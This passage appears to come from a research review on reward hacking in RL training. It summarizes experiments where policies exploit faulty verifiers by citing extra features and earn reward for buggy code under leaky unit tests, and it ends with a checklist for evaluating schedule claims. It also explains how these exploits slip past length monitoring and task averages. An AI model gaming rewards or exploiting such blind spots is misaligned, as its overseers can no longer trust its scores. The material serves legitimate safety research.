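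Each seed should fix the same starting conditions in every arm, so that the arms can be compared in pairs. If two schedules were equally good, the chance that either one would do better on all eight seeds is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. That is below 1.25%, the usual 5% threshold divided among four planned comparisons. With seven seeds the chance is 1.6%, which is too high. Eight seeds in five arms require 40 runs, and more may be necessary if the paired differences don't all favor the same schedule.

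### A test bed with seven faulty verifiers

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every output. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's tool call, and the policy explains the decision. The program goes through all 124,416 possible situations to find each minimal reason, a smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The true reward, apart from penalties for excess length or naming the wrong decision, is

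true reward = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. An explanation that cites eight features, of which three form a complete reason and five are irrelevant, has P = 0.375 and R = 1, so it earns 0.55.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 150 steps against each of seven faulty verifiers. The exact verifier also scored every output, but its scores did not affect training. Before training, the policy scored 0.731 on new rule sets. Two values in the table are from two seeds.

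| Verifier | Fault | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse | Cannot distinguish related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
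| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by citing extra features. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new rule sets while the true reward was 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring their length would have missed the exploit. The outcome-only verifier instead gave nearly every explanation full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps had no training signal.

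The stale verifier did no measurable harm. Deleting one rule changed 2.3% to 10.1% of all decisions, depending on the rule. By the end of training, the verifier scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 below their true value, but it still ranked them mostly correctly, and ranking is what matters when the policy learns from differences within a group. In a test on the training rules, it preferred the worse of two explanations only 6.6% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the sufficiency verifier.

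This is not evidence that a stale overseer is harmless when the policy has outgrown it. The missing rule was a fixed fault that affected certain situations, which the policy couldn't choose. When an overseer goes stale because the policy has changed, its errors are in the outputs the policy is learning to produce. Arunkumar and colleagues did not train or update a learned overseer, but their task would suit the five-arm design. The exact verifier would supply labels, and a separate judge of the explanations would be a further check.

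The amount of damage fitted a simple formula:

loss of true reward ≈ c × s × u

The predicted loss is c × s × u, where s is how often the verifier prefers the worse explanation, u is the share of steps with a training signal, and c is 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, the predicted loss was 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the observed loss was 0.204.

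The constants did not carry over to a second implementation. In ten sufficiency runs on the second implementation, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original, and it exceeded two standard errors in only seven runs. Changes to the adapter's size and numerical precision did not explain the difference. The measured benefit of a schedule could vary as much between setups, even if its direction is the same.

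Optimizer settings can also produce something that looks like exploitation. Under an earlier recipe with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update), one policy collapsed to 0.401 even while training on the exact reward. If the baseline is unstable, a new schedule could look protective just because it trains more gently. Training one arm on the true reward, where it is available, reveals this problem.

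### How an average hides leaked reward

In a further test on public access rules, the policy that had learned to cite extra features scored highest on average, at 0.779, although no difference between the models' averages was statistically clear. It covered 96.5% of the relevant features, which made up for citing many irrelevant ones. An average over tasks can similarly hide errors.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied this with unit tests as the reward. The tests are a program rather than a learned overseer, but like a frozen overseer they make the same errors throughout the run. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder policy on the original tests and another on the extra tests, each for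 400 GRPO steps. Both used the same 250 problems, compute and five seeds. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

In the case mentioned earlier, leaky tests added 8.37 points to the training reward, but on new problems the policy trained on the extra tests was ahead by only 0.20 percentage points. The upper 95% confidence limit was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as tolerable. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

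But Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% contained real bugs (95% confidence interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. Treating every failure as a bug would have about doubled the estimate. In two other model families, 45% and 63% had real bugs.

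The average hides this partly because the leak is concentrated in a minority of problems. On the 77 training problems that Zhang had identified beforehand as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. On the 47 new problems that were leaky, the policy trained on the original tests was 1.60 points behind. That lowers the average over all 292 evaluation problems by only 47 × 1.60 / 292, or 0.26 points, which small gains on the other problems can offset.

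The loss on leaky new problems is uncertain. Zhang looked for it only after seeing the data, the five problems with the largest differences account for 60% of it, and the difference was in the opposite direction in a second model family. The evidence for the concentration on training problems is much stronger, because it appeared in all three families in a planned test.

The other reason is that the policy already made most of these errors before training. On nine of the 11 problems where wrong programs kept earning reward, the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs at least as often among the programs that passed only the original tests. GRPO gives the same reward to a right program and an accepted wrong one in the same group, so it doesn't favor the wrong one. Some groups did push the policy toward wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the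 original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests.

Still, Zhang found no growth in planned runs of 800 steps with the other two model families, although the test could have missed a modest rise in one of them. Bugs therefore received the leaked reward throughout training without becoming more common. A stronger policy or a longer run could produce a different result.

Developers testing a schedule can look for the same pattern by sorting prompts before training by how often the overseer accepts wrong answers. Zhang did this with 16 programs per problem from the untrained model. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where the wrongly rewarded programs later appeared. If a schedule reduces exploitation, the benefit should be largest on the prompts where the overseer accepted wrong answers most often before training.

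### A checklist for claims about schedules

These questions apply to any paper that says its schedule prevents reward hacking, the more common name for exploitation:

- Did the true reward improve, or did the policy just learn less?
- Did the judge of the final results stay out of training, including the decisions about when to pause?
- Did every arm use the same number of labels, with those for checks included?
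- Did every policy get the same number of updates, and did the run last long enough for a frozen overseer to fail?
- How do the policies compare at the same KL divergence from the same starting point?
- What happens when the labels serve directly as the reward?
- If a trigger decides when to retrain, does it beat both random and evenly spaced retraining?
- Is the difference larger than the variation between seeds?
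- What happened on the prompts where the overseer was least reliable?
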